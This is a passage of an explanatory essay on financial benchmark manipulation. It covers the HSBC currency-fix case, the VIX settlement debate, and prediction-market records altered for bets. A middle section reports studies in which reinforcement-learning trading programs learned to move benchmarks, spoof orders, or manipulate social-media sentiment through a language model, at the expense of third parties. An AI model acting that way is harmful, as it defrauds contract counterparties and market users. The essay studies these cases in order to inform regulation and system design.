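Bloomberg reported in June 2013 that dealers at major banks were sharing information about their clients' orders before the fix. In November 2014 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), a British regulator, fined five banks. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2014) to HSBC reconstructs one afternoon. HSBC's clients wanted to sell pounds, so this time the bank stood to gain from a lower fix.

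At 3:25 p.m. HSBC's trader told a trader at another bank that he had £400 million to sell at the fix. The other trader had £150 million to sell. The HSBC trader wrote "lets go", and the other replied "yeah baby". HSBC also asked a trader at a third bank to find out who else was selling. When the traders learned that another firm planned to buy, one of them arranged a private trade with it before the fix so that its purchases wouldn't hold the price up, a practice traders called "clearing the decks".

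HSBC sold about £70 million before the window opened, while the pound fell from $1.6044 to $1.6009. In the first five seconds of the window it offered another £101 million, and the price buyers were bidding fell to $1.6000. It sold £311 million during the window and accounted for 51% of the pounds sold for dollars on the Reuters platform in that minute. The fix was $1.6003. HSBC made about $162,000, and one of the traders wrote "nice work gents".

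The early sales probably produced most of that profit. If HSBC sold the £70 million at about the midpoint of the fall before the window, it made roughly $160,000 on those sales, which fits the model. But HSBC did have £400 million to sell for its clients, and it sold slightly less than that. An honest dealer with the same orders would also have pushed the price down, and the FCA did not estimate what the fix would otherwise have been. The conversations are much stronger evidence of manipulation than the trades.

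The FCA fined HSBC £216 million for failing to control its traders, not for moving the fix, and said it was not practicable to calculate how much the bank had gained. It also fined Citibank, JPMorgan Chase, the Royal Bank of Scotland and UBS, bringing the total to £1.1 billion. The FCA reported that on the same day American regulators imposed penalties of more than $2.1 billion on some or all of the five banks, and the Swiss regulator took 134 million francs from UBS. The FCA later fined Barclays £284 million. When it announced the 2014 fines, the FCA accepted the hedging defence in principle, saying that firms may trade to manage the risk of client orders and may profit from doing so.

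In May 2015 four banks pleaded guilty in the United States to manipulating the currency market, and by the end of that year nine banks had agreed to pay investors about $2 billion, as Saakvitne recounts. Prosecutors had less success against individual traders. In October 2018 a New York jury acquitted three former London traders from JPMorgan, Citigroup and Barclays of conspiring to fix prices. Prosecutors had to prove an agreement between competitors, and sharing information alone is not one.

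Private claims over benchmarks can still depend on this distinction. According to End and colleagues, as of July 2026, claimants in the United States, Britain and the European Union usually rely on competition law, which requires them to show collusion. Regulators often pursue the same conduct under separate laws on fraud or manipulation. A bank can therefore face several cases over the same afternoon's trading, each with its own legal standard.

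### Lengthening the window to five minutes

On 15 February 2015 the administrator lengthened the window to five minutes, as an international group of regulators had recommended. A manipulator would now have to hold the price up or down for longer to influence the fix, and more people would have time to trade against the move. Evans and colleagues studied the effects using every order and trade in five currency pairs on the Reuters platform, from late 2012 to mid-2015 and in the first half of 2017. Unusually, the data identified the firm behind each order.

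The study's best evidence that the fix improved comes from price reversals. If heavy trading pushes a price away from its normal level, the price should come back afterwards. In most quarters from 2012 to 2014, prices that rose going into the fix tended to fall in the next fifteen minutes, and prices that fell tended to rise. From 2015 this pattern largely disappeared. The longer window may have been responsible, but so may the investigations, which had already given dealers good reason to stop colluding. Honest hedging concentrated in one minute could also have caused some of the earlier reversals. The study found no improvement on another test, since the fix was no closer to the day's average price after the change.

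The researchers also simulated manipulation by inserting five distorted prices into a series of random price movements. The distortion moved the fix about half as far with the longer window, but by less than a hundredth of a percent in both cases. This mainly confirms that a few odd prices have little effect on a median. The simulated manipulator did not affect anyone else's price, whereas HSBC's sales drove the whole market down.

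The longer window made the fix harder for honest users to match. The typical gap between the average price that traders got during the window and the fix rose from 1.2 basis points in the three months before the change to 7.1 in the three months after. On a £100 million order, those gaps are worth about £12,000 and £71,000. The gap can produce a gain or a loss, so it is mainly a risk rather than a steady loss, but index funds are designed to avoid that kind of risk.

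Prices move further in five minutes than in one, so someone who makes only a few trades may miss the median by more. In a simulation, this effect alone roughly doubled the gap. Splitting an order into five trades would reduce it by about 60%, but many smaller users couldn't do this because the platform's minimum trade was one million pounds, euros or Australian dollars. Evans and colleagues attribute part of the remaining increase to wider differences between buying and selling prices. The fivefold increase is probably less reliable than the doubling, because it comes from six months of trading and a measure that gives extra weight to large misses. A few volatile days could have raised it substantially. For the Swedish krona against the euro, the gap narrowed.

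Users seem to have accepted the compromise. The administrator reported that most respondents to its request for feedback thought five minutes "about right", and some worried that a longer window would increase tracking error, according to The Full FX's *Want Change at the Fix?* (2022). The compromise still costs investors money on busy days, such as the end of each month, when funds adjust their currency holdings, often in the same direction. Lambert (2025), in *What Happened at the Month-End Fix?*, calculated that at the end of April 2025 investors could have saved $842 per million dollars traded by using a rival benchmark with a 20-minute window, more than double the average for 2024.

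### The VIX settlement

The same argument about hedging has arisen over the VIX, an index of how much investors expect the American stock market to swing. Cboe, the Chicago exchange that runs the index, calculates it from the prices of options on the S&P 500. An option gives its owner the right to buy or sell at a set price, and is worth more when people expect bigger swings. Traders also buy and sell contracts that pay according to the VIX. Some expire each month, and Cboe settles them using option prices from a special auction. Someone with a large VIX contract could therefore buy options in the auction and push up their prices, which would raise the contract's payout.

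Griffin and Shams (2018), in *Manipulation in the VIX?*, found that trading in S&P 500 options jumps at settlement. Their data run from January 2008 to April 2015, according to Newswise's *Study uncovers large scale volatility index VIX manipulation*. The jump occurs only in "out-of-the-money" options, which would be worthless if they expired at the current share price, and only in those that count towards the VIX. It is larger for options that influence the VIX more.

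BloombergQuint's *Is the VIX Being Gamed?* reports an innocent explanation from Cboe. A trader whose VIX contract expires that morning loses its protection against market swings and may want to replace it by buying options. The options in the VIX formula are a natural choice, and the trader would want more of those with more weight in the formula. Hedging would therefore produce much of the pattern that looks like manipulation.

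Griffin and Shams tried to determine whether hedging or manipulation explained the jumps. They compared options to buy with options to sell, examined how many contracts remained open around the settlement, and looked at a similar European volatility contract that settles by a different method. Traders in Europe also replace expiring contracts, so hedging should produce similar jumps there. Griffin and Shams concluded that the results fit manipulation but not hedging. These tests make hedging a less likely explanation, but volume figures can't show what a particular buyer intended, and the study has no equivalent of the currency traders' messages.

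### When a contract market is too large

Both disputes depend on intent, which outsiders can rarely observe. Zhang (2018), in *Competition and Manipulation in Derivative Contract Markets*, instead examines how much traders stand to gain from manipulation. Many contracts pay according to the price of something else, such as oil, gold or a currency. The total value of the contracts is often far larger than the value of the trades that set the price. Zhang shows that this difference need not make manipulation worthwhile if the underlying market is competitive enough.

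Suppose a trader holds contracts that pay more when the price of oil rises. The trader can buy oil to push the price up, but then owns more oil than it wants, and each extra barrel is worth less to it. It has to buy a great deal to have much effect if many other firms will sell more oil after a small price rise, but a modest purchase may be enough if few will.

Zhang measures this with a trader's "capacity share", which is how much the trader's own demand for the asset changes when the price changes, divided by the same figure for the whole market. A trader with a capacity share of one-tenth will buy roughly one extra unit of the asset for every ten units covered by its contracts, or about 100 extra barrels if it has contracts on 1,000. If its capacity share is one-third, it buys about 333 extra barrels, and it has fewer competitors to hold the price down.

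This helps clarify what determines c, the cost of moving a measure in the earlier model. A benchmark can be cheap to move even in a large market if one participant dominates the trading that the administrator uses to calculate it, as HSBC did during its minute of selling.

Zhang uses American regulators' data on large traders to estimate that the biggest trader's capacity share ranges from about one-tenth to one-third, depending on the contract market. In the most competitive market, contracts could cover about ten times the volume of the asset traded before manipulation substantially distorted the price. In the least competitive, manipulation could be a concern even if contracts covered only slightly more than the volume traded.

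Zhang also compared the London gold price with the VIX settlement. Gold dealers in London set a reference price in auctions held twice a day. Zhang estimated from their bids that if they held contracts on five to ten times as much gold as the auction sells, manipulation would add variation equal to only about 4% to 15% of the ordinary variation in price between auctions. For the VIX settlement, the model predicts that manipulation would cause about 22 times as much variation as real changes in expected market swings. The VIX formula relies partly on options that hardly anyone otherwise trades, so small purchases can move their prices a long way.

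The VIX figure is a prediction of what traders would do if they pursued every profitable opportunity, not an estimate of what they did. It supports Griffin and Shams's view that the settlement is easy to move, but it can't show whether the people buying options in the auction were manipulating the settlement or replacing their expired contracts.

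## A trading program that learned to move a benchmark

The dispute over the VIX settlement is hard to resolve because outsiders can't see the traders' motives. In a simulated market, researchers can choose those motives. Shearer, Rauterberg and Wellman built such a market at the University of Michigan for *An Agent-Based Model of Financial Benchmark Manipulation* (2019) and gave one trader contracts that paid according to a benchmark. For a follow-up, *Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark* (2022), Shearer and Rauterberg also tested strategies found by reinforcement learning, which trains a program by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward.

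The follow-up connects financial manipulation with a problem in AI design. Training pushes a program towards whatever earns reward. If a program is rewarded for the value of contracts tied to a benchmark, it may learn to move the benchmark even though nobody told it to.

### The simulated market

Eleven traders buy and sell a single security over 10,000 time steps in a continuous double auction, the system most stock exchanges use. Anyone can post a price at any time, and a trade happens as soon as a buyer's price meets a seller's. Every order is for one unit. The security's underlying value drifts at random but tends to return to 100,000 points.

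Ten of the eleven are background traders with no interest in the benchmark. Each comes to the market about 50 times. On each visit, it cancels its old order, receives an imprecise estimate of the underlying value and chooses at random whether to buy or sell. It then works out what one more unit would be worth to it, which depends partly on its own needs and falls with each additional unit. It sets a price that would give it a randomly chosen profit of up to 1,000 points. Economists call such traders "zero-intelligence" because they don't plan ahead or try to predict what others will do.

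Background traders' one strategic choice is how readily to accept a price that someone else has already posted. Suppose a unit is worth 100,000 to a trader who is about to bid 99,400, which would yield a profit of 600. If the trader's threshold is 80%, it will accept any offer that leaves it at least 80% of that profit, or 480, so it buys at once from a seller asking 99,520 or less. The researchers allowed five thresholds, from 10% to 100%.

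When trading ends, the simulation calculates the benchmark as a volume-weighted average price (VWAP), which earlier theoretical work had found fairly robust. Since every trade is for one unit, the VWAP here is the average of all trade prices.

### The manipulator's reward

The eleventh trader also holds contracts tied to the benchmark. The researchers calculate its result as:

total reward = trading profit + (holdings × benchmark)

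The manipulator's contract holdings are either 40 or −40. With holdings of 40, it gains 40 points for each point the benchmark rises, so its stake, s in the earlier model, is 40. With −40, it gains when the benchmark falls. No trader can own more than 10 units of the security, so the contracts cover four times as much as the manipulator could hold.

In the 2019 experiment, the manipulator follows a hand-written rule. It picks a price as a background trader would, then shifts that price in the direction that makes its contracts more valuable. With holdings of 40 and a shift of 2,500, a manipulator that would have bid 99,400 for a unit worth 100,000 bids 101,900 instead. When it sells, it asks for 2,500 more than it otherwise would, so it rarely adds a low price to the average.

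The manipulator could choose a shift of 0, 500, 1,000, 2,500 or 5,000. In every version of the market, the researchers found an equilibrium in which it chose 2,500. This fits the earlier model of stake and cost, but because the manipulator had only five options, the best shift could be anywhere between 1,000 and 5,000.

### How the researchers estimated equilibria

Shearer and colleagues looked for equilibria with and without manipulation and compared them. An equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which no trader could do better by changing only their own. Adding a manipulator while holding everyone else's strategy fixed would be misleading, because background traders might behave differently when a manipulator is around.

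The market is too complicated to solve with algebra, so the researchers estimated the payoffs by simulation. They ran each combination of strategies at least 50,000 times and averaged the results, because luck has a large effect on any single run. Then they checked whether any trader would have earned more with a different strategy. If so, that combination was not an equilibrium, and they tried others.

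Ten interchangeable background traders can split among five strategies in 1,001 ways, and the manipulator's five options bring the total to 5,005 combinations. To keep the work manageable, the researchers approximated the ten traders with three, which reduces the total to 175. This approximation could miss an equilibrium or suggest a false one, though similar approximations have worked well elsewhere.

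The researchers repeated the exercise in three kinds of market, ranging from one with small price shocks and very poor information to one with large shocks and good information. The manipulator pushed the benchmark up in some runs and down in others. It always lost money on its trades and made back more than it lost through its contracts. This overall profit partly follows from the method, because a manipulator that did better by trading honestly would have done so in equilibrium. The effects on everyone else are therefore more informative.

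### Who gained and who paid

As a group, the background traders earned more when the market contained a manipulator, because it bought from them at high prices or sold to them at low ones. Shearer and colleagues conclude that these traders have no reason to stop the manipulation by refusing to trade with it. The people on the other side of the manipulator's contracts, who are not in the market, bear the losses.

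In the paper, manipulation raises the traders' total surplus, which includes the manipulator's gain on its contracts, but lowers their market surplus, which counts only the gains from trading. A small example with invented numbers shows how both can happen.

Suppose nineteen trades have taken place at 100,000. A background trader values a unit it owns at 101,000, while the manipulator values it at only 100,000, so without manipulation the trader would keep it. The manipulator buys it for 102,000. It loses 2,000 on the purchase, but the average of the twenty trades rises to 100,100, and its 40 contracts gain 100 points each.

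| | Gain from trading | Gain from contracts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulator | −2,000 | +4,000 | +2,000 |
| Background trader | +1,000 | 0 | +1,000 |
| Both traders | −1,000 | +4,000 | +3,000 |
| Other side of the contracts | 0 | −4,000 | −4,000 |
| Everyone | −1,000 | 0 | −1,000 |

The market surplus falls by 1,000 because the unit has moved to someone who values it less. The traders' total surplus rises by 3,000 only because it excludes the 4,000 lost by the other side of the contracts. With that loss included, manipulation has made the whole group worse off.

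The same manipulation would lose money in a busier market. If the purchase came after 99 trades instead of 19, it would raise the average by only 20 points. The contracts would gain 800, and the manipulator would be 1,200 worse off. In this simple case, overpaying is profitable only if the contracts cover more units than people trade while the benchmark is being calculated. The same comparison mattered in Zhang's contract markets.

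The claim that background traders have no reason to object depends on the assumption that they don't use the benchmark. Many participants in real markets do, such as index funds that buy pounds at the currency fix. Even in the simulation, the gain is a total for ten traders, and a trader who wanted the unit that the manipulator bought may well have lost out.

### From a written rule to a learned one

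The 2019 manipulator could only shift its prices by a fixed amount, and the researchers noted that a trader who responded to the state of the market might do better. Deep reinforcement learning is one way to find such a strategy. A neural network, which is a formula with many adjustable numbers, takes in what the trader can observe and produces an order. Training adjusts the numbers so that the orders tend to earn more reward, without anyone having to write an instruction such as "add 2,500".

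Shearer and Rauterberg reported the same pattern with both kinds of manipulator. The manipulator earned less from trading and much more from the benchmark. The traders' total surplus rose, the market surplus fell, and the holders of opposite contracts lost money.

This differs from the usual case of specification gaming, in which an AI system scores highly on its stated objective without doing what its designer wanted. Here the reward counts real gains, which the program's owner would receive. The program games the benchmark, and third parties bear the cost. A designer who checked only whether the program made money would find nothing wrong.

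### Profiting from price movements without contracts

Leaving the contracts out of the reward would remove this incentive, but a program can sometimes still profit from trading alone by moving prices. Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026), in *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, studied a simulated market where this is possible. Their trader has no benchmark contracts, starts with no shares and must end with none.

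The opportunity arises because large trades move the price proportionally less than small ones. In the main experiment, a sale twenty times as large moves the price only about 1.35 times as far. A trader who buys shares in twenty equal lots and sells them all at once therefore pushes the price up twenty steps and down less than one and a half, so the sale takes place near the highest price. Each trade also has a cost that rises with the square of its size, so the scheme works only with small amounts.

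The researchers trained a program on 500 practice rounds of 21 steps each. Its inputs were the time, the current price and its own holdings. One neural network set how much to trade, and a second estimated the reward that would follow. Training adjusted the first network towards trades with higher estimated rewards. The program learned to buy for twenty steps and sell everything at the last.

They compared it with a more traditional approach that had the advantage of starting with the correct formula for how trades move prices. It still had to estimate the formula's three parameters from 500 or 5,000 simulated orders before calculating the best strategy. The table gives the average cash from each round trip, in units of 0.0001, at three levels of volatility (the size of the market's random price movements).

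| Volatility | Known parameters | Estimated from 500 orders | Estimated from 5,000 orders | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0168 | 48 | −5,942 | −4,082 | 11 |
| 0.0030 | 25 | −2,562 | 1 | 5 |
| 0.0020 | 23 | −1,071 | 13 | 5 |

With the same amount of data, the learning program did far better than the traditional approach, whose estimates were sometimes badly wrong. At medium volatility, it also did slightly better than a version of the traditional approach that had ten times as much data. That version made a statistically significant profit in only 5% of repetitions, about the rate expected by chance. At low volatility, the version with more data did better than the learning program.

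These results call for some caution because the learning program made clear profits only in calmer markets. At the highest volatility, which the researchers had derived from Microsoft's share price, its average profit was too small to distinguish from zero. At medium volatility, the program earned a fifth of what the calculation with known parameters earned, though only the program's profit was statistically significant, because its results varied much less.

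The reward formula is a more serious problem. As published, it credits the program with the value of shares it buys instead of deducting their cost. Tsaknaki and colleagues acknowledge that this explains why the program learned to buy first, and when they reversed the sign, it sold first. Because the rules force the program to close its position at the last step, one with only a bias towards buying would produce much the same pattern. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence that the program discovered manipulation than its profits make it seem.

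In a second study from July 2026, a trained program had far more power over the market. In *Square-Root Price Impact Is Necessary for Endogenous Manipulation Cycles in Learning-Agent Markets*, Zhou, Chen and Wei (2026) placed one institution among 20,000 simulated small investors who tend to follow recent price movements. The institution had enough money to buy a quarter of the available shares at the starting price. They trained it by evolutionary search, testing many versions of its neural network and building on the ones with the best returns.

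The institution learned to buy for about 26 days, push the price up for 38 days by placing buy and sell orders at the same time, sell for 130 days, and wait 28 days before starting again. Over 2,000 trading days, it completed 8 to 11 cycles and earned an average return of 37.7%, while buying and holding lost 33.4%. The original training included a bonus for completed cycles, but the institution still completed 6 to 11 when retrained without it. The small investors never learned to recognise the manipulation.

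Zhou and colleagues argue that these cycles depend on how prices respond to trades. In their market, a trade four times as large moves the price twice as far. When they made price movements proportional to trade size in simplified equations, the self-sustaining cycles disappeared. A market with proportional movements might still be unsafe, because in their tests, institutions slightly too small to sustain a cycle still made money.

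In other simulations, programs mislead other traders instead of just outbidding them. Spoofing means placing orders to give a false impression of supply or demand, then cancelling them. *Can Algorithms Learn to Manipulate the Order Book in Electronic Markets?* (Cartea, 2023) describes conditions under which a learning program will discover spoofing, and reports that data from the Nasdaq stock exchange meet them. In *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents* (Byrd, 2025), a trading program controlled a language model that posted to a social media feed read by other simulated traders. The program learned to increase its profit by manipulating the tone of the posts.

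### Intent when a program manipulates

Many rules against manipulation depend on what the trader meant to do. American law, for example, defines spoofing as placing a bid or offer with the intent to cancel it before execution. A program may leave no evidence of intent like the currency dealers' chat messages. Tsaknaki and colleagues cite earlier warnings that rules designed around human intent and accountability could work poorly for autonomous traders.

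A prosecutor would have little trouble with the 2019 manipulator. Its code contains an instruction to raise its prices whenever its contracts gain from a higher benchmark, and an honest purpose for that is hard to think of. A learned strategy is stored as numbers in a neural network, without any such instruction. Its designer might truthfully say that they never told it to manipulate anything and didn't know that it would.

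One answer is that a designer who rewards a program for a higher benchmark, and lets it trade in the market that sets the benchmark, gives it both an incentive and a way to raise the benchmark. After the Michigan experiments, such a designer can hardly call the result unforeseeable. A legal standard based on recklessness, or on what a careful designer should have expected, could cover this case without proof that someone wanted the benchmark to move.

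That answer is much less convincing for a program rewarded only for trading profit, since almost every trading program has that objective. Tsaknaki and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment in which an evolutionary program learned to pump up a price and then sell by exploiting simulated traders who followed trends, although its builder had not intended it to manipulate the market. A firm could also accidentally let its contracts influence which program it uses. If it trains several programs on trading profit alone but keeps whichever one coincides with the highest profit for the whole firm, it will tend to select programs that move benchmarks in its favour.

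An investigator with access to a trading program can rerun it in the same market with its holdings changed from 40 to −40. Nobody could replay a LIBOR submission with the trader's position reversed. In the Michigan model, a change in the program's orders would be strong evidence of manipulation, because the reward ignores risk and so gives the program no reason to hedge. A real firm's program may have good reason to trade differently when its contracts change, so investigators would still have to answer the defence that it was hedging.

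Competition law has a related difficulty because prosecutors have to prove an agreement. Fortune (2025) describes simulations by Wharton researchers in which trading bots "collectively" held back from aggressive trading without anyone telling them to. If the bots never communicated, it is unclear what a prosecutor could cite as the agreement.

Some proposals avoid the question of intent by requiring the people who build trading programs to prevent manipulation. Tsaknaki and colleagues suggest building constraints against manipulation into the training. They also describe a 2016 experiment by Martínez-Miranda, McGroarty and Tsang that let a program choose between honest and manipulative actions, and examined how penalties, trading costs and market conditions affected whether manipulation was profitable. However, the designer needs a way to detect manipulation to penalise it during training,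 and the program may learn to avoid detection rather than stop manipulating.

Shearer and colleagues put more weight on benchmark design. International principles and European rules already require administrators to use sound methods and good data, but as of 2019 regulators had not prescribed in detail how trades should enter a benchmark. The researchers doubt that administrators will solve the problem on their own. Users find it hard to leave an established benchmark even when a better one exists, and many administrators earn little from their benchmarks, so they have less incentive to improve them than the public interest would justify.

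### How far the simulations are from real markets

In a market with only eleven traders, each has unusual influence over the average price. Savani, Turocy and Wellman varied how easy it was to trade in a simulated market and found that spoofing was much less profitable, and harmed other traders less, when trading was easy. The same probably applies to benchmark manipulation, though it is a different practice, because more trading makes an average harder to move. The Michigan results are therefore most relevant to benchmarks based on thin trading, such as the VIX settlement, and least relevant to those based on heavy trading, such as SOFR.

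The simulations also leave out much of what would restrain a real manipulator. In the Michigan market, nobody investigates or imposes fines, and no rival with opposite contracts tries to push the benchmark the other way. The program also doesn't lose real money while it learns. The researchers could run the same market tens of thousands of times, while a trading firm sees each day once and has to build its own simulation to get more practice.

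None of these studies identifies a real program that learned to manipulate a benchmark. In the LIBOR and currency cases, people asked for favours or made plans with one another. The lack of a known case is only weak evidence that no program has done this. Wellman (2016), in *Autonomous Agents in Financial Markets*, told a meeting on AI safety that algorithms already accounted for a major share of trading and that firms kept their specific methods highly secret. An investigator who saw only a program's trades might not be able to tell manipulation from hedging.

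## Betting markets that settle on other people's records

The manipulator in the Michigan experiments had to lose money on trades to move its benchmark. On prediction markets, websites where people trade contracts on real-world events, someone can bet on tomorrow's temperature in Paris. The bettor can't change the weather by trading, but may be able to change the thermometer reading that decides the bet. The records that settle these contracts often belong to organisations that never agreed to take part.

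### How a contract depends on an outside source

A typical contract pays $1 if a stated event happens and nothing if it doesn't. If a contract on rain tomorrow costs 30 cents, a buyer makes 70 cents if it rains and loses 30 cents if it doesn't. Buying makes sense for anyone who thinks the chance of rain is above 30%, so people read the price as a probability. On Polymarket, one of the largest prediction markets, users trade with one another, so one user's gain is another's loss.

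Somebody also has to decide whether the event happened. Polymarket's rules for each contract set out what counts and often name a source, such as a government website. Naming a source speeds up settlement and reduces disputes. It also makes the source a reference measure and its publisher an administrator, usually unpaid and sometimes unaware of the role. The British Bankers' Association knew that lenders were using LIBOR, but a weather service publishes temperatures for pilots and forecasters, and until recently it had little reason to protect its thermometers from tampering by gamblers.

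Altering a record is different from insider trading, the more familiar complaint about these markets. In January 2026, a new Polymarket account bet more than $30,000 on the removal of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, hours before American forces captured him. The account collected more than $436,000, according to DL News' *Polymarket bettors bag big win betting on the weather*. If the bettor knew about the operation, other bettors lost money to someone with secret information, but the public record of Maduro's capture was still correct. Someone who alters a record also misleads people who use it for other purposes and may never have heard of the bet.

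### The Russian advance in Myrnohrad

The Institute for the Study of War, a think tank in Washington, publishes an interactive map of the fighting in Ukraine. It makes the map for lawmakers, soldiers and news organisations, but Polymarket has often used it to settle bets on which side holds a town.

In November 2025, Polymarket users bet $1.3 million on whether Russia would take the eastern Ukrainian town of Myrnohrad by the middle of the month. Russian forces had reached the outskirts, but most observers thought they were very unlikely to take the town in time. A $100 bet that they would could make a profit of up to $33,000, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Think tanker altered Ukraine war map before big Polymarket payout*. Then someone at a think tank edited its map of the war to show Russia in control of a key intersection, although there was no sign of such an advance. The bet paid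 out, and the edit was gone by the next morning.

The institute confirmed part of this in its *Statement on ISW Mapping Methodology* (2025). It apologised for an "unauthorized and unapproved edit", which it dated to the night of 15–16 November, Washington time, and said that staff had removed it before the next day's work began. The statement did not mention betting. 404 Media's *'Unauthorized' Edit to Ukraine's Frontline Maps Point to Polymarket's War Betting* puts the change earlier, just before 10:48 UTC (5:48 a.m. in Washington) on 15 November. If both times are right, the bet had paid out before the night the institute named, but both news reports place the edit shortly before the payout.

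It is less clear who made the edit and why. On 18 November the institute removed a researcher's name from its map credits and website, and an unnamed source told Responsible Statecraft that the institute had fired him. The institute did not confirm this. Even if the report is correct, it doesn't prove that he had bet on the outcome or was working for someone who had. The timing is suspicious, but the evidence establishes only that someone made an edit without permission.

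### Threats over a missile report

On 10 March 2026, during the war between Iran and Israel, a missile exploded in a forested area outside the Israeli city of Beit Shemesh. Emanuel Fabian, military correspondent of *The Times of Israel*, reported on the paper's live blog that it had hit open ground and injured nobody. Within hours, a stranger emailed him, asking him to change the report to say that only a fragment of an interceptor had fallen. He then received more requests by email and on social media.

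In *Gamblers trying to win a bet on Polymarket*, Fabian (2026) traced the requests to a contract on whether Iran would strike Israel that day. The contract paid "Yes" if Iran launched a drone, missile or air strike on Israeli soil. Missiles that Israel intercepted did not count, even if they landed in Israel and caused damage, so people who had bet "No" needed the explosion to have come from an intercepted missile. Fabian told the first correspondent that, based on what he knew from the Israeli military, the explosion came from a warhead. Footage also showed a much larger explosion than a fragment would normally cause.

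The people who wanted the report changed tried several methods. Someone circulated a fake email in which Fabian appeared to promise a correction. A journalist at another outlet passed on a request from an acquaintance. The acquaintance later admitted to betting on Polymarket and offered the journalist a share of his winnings for persuading Fabian. A man calling himself Haim then sent WhatsApp messages with deadlines, details about Fabian's family and an offer of money. He wrote that if Fabian made his group lose $900,000, "we will invest no less than that to finish you". Fabian went to the police and did not change the report.

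Fabian writes that people had wagered more than $14 million on 10 March. If this figure is trading volume, it counts a contract again each time someone resells it, so the amount that depended on the final result may have been much smaller. The $900,000 is only the sender's claim, and he had reason to exaggerate.

The evidence that Fabian was pressured is strong. He quotes the messages at length, and Polymarket condemned the threats and said it had banned the accounts of everyone involved. Fabian said in KWIT's interview *People who had placed online bets on the war* that the police could identify the man behind the WhatsApp messages from his phone number. This evidence doesn't show how many people took part or how much they had bet.

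Other news organisations also rely on such reports. One of the emails to Fabian complained that an Indian business site was already quoting his account of the missile. A false correction could have spread in the same way and misled readers about how well Israel's air defences were working. Fabian worries that another journalist might accept a share of the winnings. Bribery could be harder to detect than threats, because neither side would want to report it.

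### Two temperature spikes in Paris

Polymarket also offered daily contracts on the highest temperature in Paris. It settled them on readings from a single automatic weather station that Météo-France, the national weather service, ran at Charles de Gaulle airport.

On the evening of 6 April 2026, the station's temperature reading suddenly rose by about 4°C and then fell back. The rise on 15 April was larger. The temperature had peaked at 18.8°C in the late afternoon and fallen to 16.9°C when the reading jumped to 21.9°C in 12 minutes, according to station data in Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026). Humidity dropped sharply at about the same time. Mealha's *Hair dryer trick behind €25,000 win?* dates the second spike to 19 April, but the station data and most other reports support the 15th. Polymarket changed weather stations on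 the 19th, which may explain the confusion.

The contracts for the two days attracted about $1.4 million in bets, and each drew more than twice the usual amount for Paris that month. DL News reports that one account turned $735 into nearly $14,000 on 6 April and won another $2,200 on a related bet, while Mealha puts one user's profit that day at almost €30,000. NPR's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026) reports that on 15 April another account bet $119 that the day's high would not be 18°C and made a profit of $21,398. The bet was about 20 times the size of the account's usual bet. Its owner deleted the account after local meteorologists ruled out a natural cause.

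There is good evidence that something interfered with the thermometer. An analytics firm found no similar spike at any other station in the area. Météo-France's technicians inspected the site, and the agency filed a complaint with the airport police, citing "physical findings regarding one of our instruments" as well as the sensor data. Ruben Hallali, a meteorologist who reported the anomaly, said that holding a portable heat source near the sensor for a few minutes would be enough to cause the spike. Members of a weather forum speculated that someone had used a battery-powered hairdryer, but the cause was still unconfirmed when Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim reported the case for CNN in *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets*. The Paris prosecutor's cybercrime unit opened an investigation on 4 May. The published evidence does not connect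 any of the winning bettors to the sensor.

The bettors' winnings were small compared with the harm a false reading could cause. Airports use temperature, wind and visibility readings to choose runways and space out aircraft, and Hallali warned that an error could be dangerous. His company certifies weather data for insurance policies that pay automatically when a reading crosses a set level. A falsely high temperature reading could therefore trigger insurance payouts as well as betting payouts.

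### Why cheap records and long shots are a bad combination

In the earlier model of stake and cost, the agent gains a little more for each point the measure moves. These contracts pay all or nothing, so the agent only has to push the record past the threshold that decides the bet. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the winnings, the cost of altering the record and the risk of punishment.

Suppose someone spends $100 on contracts and then alters the record so that the contracts pay out. The table shows the profit at different contract prices, before subtracting the cost of tampering and assuming the purchases don't raise the price.

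| Price of a $1 contract | Contracts bought | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| 50 cents | 200 | $100 |
| 10 cents | 1,000 | $900 |
| 1 cent | 10,000 | $9,900 |
| 0.5 cents | 20,000 | $19,900 |

Less likely outcomes offer larger profits because their contracts are cheaper. The last row is close to the Paris bet of 15 April, in which the bettor paid just over half a cent for each dollar of payout. If a tool for heating the sensor costs $50 and the chance of punishment is one in ten, the penalty must be worth about $198,500 to make the scheme unprofitable.

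A busier market makes it easier to build up a large stake, as with an interest-rate or currency benchmark, but warming a thermometer takes the same effort however much people bet. A record that was safe when nobody bet on it can therefore become worth altering, even though its keeper has changed nothing.

How hard a record is to alter depends partly on who has access to it. An employee who could already edit the institute's map would have needed only a few minutes and a willingness to risk their job. Changing Fabian's report would also have taken minutes, but nobody could persuade him to do it, so his honesty was the report's main protection.

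The most profitable outcomes to fake are the ones that look most absurd, so outsiders are more likely to notice them. A rise of 5°C at the end of an April day attracts attention. But if a contract paid out when the temperature reached 20°C, and the true high was 19.7°C, a cheat would have to add only a few tenths of a degree to the reading. At 50 cents a contract, the cheat would only double their money, but the false reading would be much harder to distinguish from ordinary weather.

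### What the institute and Polymarket changed

The Institute for the Study of War now puts a notice on its map while staff are editing it, warning that the map does not yet represent its assessment for the day. A second notice marks the final version. A market that waited for the final version would have avoided settling on the Myrnohrad edit, if staff had caught the edit by then. Waiting would not protect a market from a false advance that survived the day's review. The institute also told 404 Media that it "strenuously objects" to the use of its maps for betting, but the maps are public, so markets can still use them.

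On 19 April Polymarket began settling its Paris contracts with readings from Le Bourget, another airport near the city. The contracts no longer relied on a sensor that someone appeared to have tampered with twice, but they still depended on a single station. Requiring several nearby stations to agree would have made tampering much harder. Polymarket did not cancel the contracts for the two suspicious days or refund the losing bets, according to Mealha.

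Polymarket made a more substantial change to its cryptocurrency bets in August 2026, when it began settling contracts on seven cryptocurrencies using an average price over time to make manipulation harder (Carter 2026, *Polymarket ajuste la résolution des marchés de crypto-monnaies pour contrer la manipulation*). Regulators lengthened the window for the 4 p.m. currency fix for a similar reason. An average wouldn't help with bets on a daily high temperature, because one brief spike can set the high.

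### The French block and the value of the forecasts

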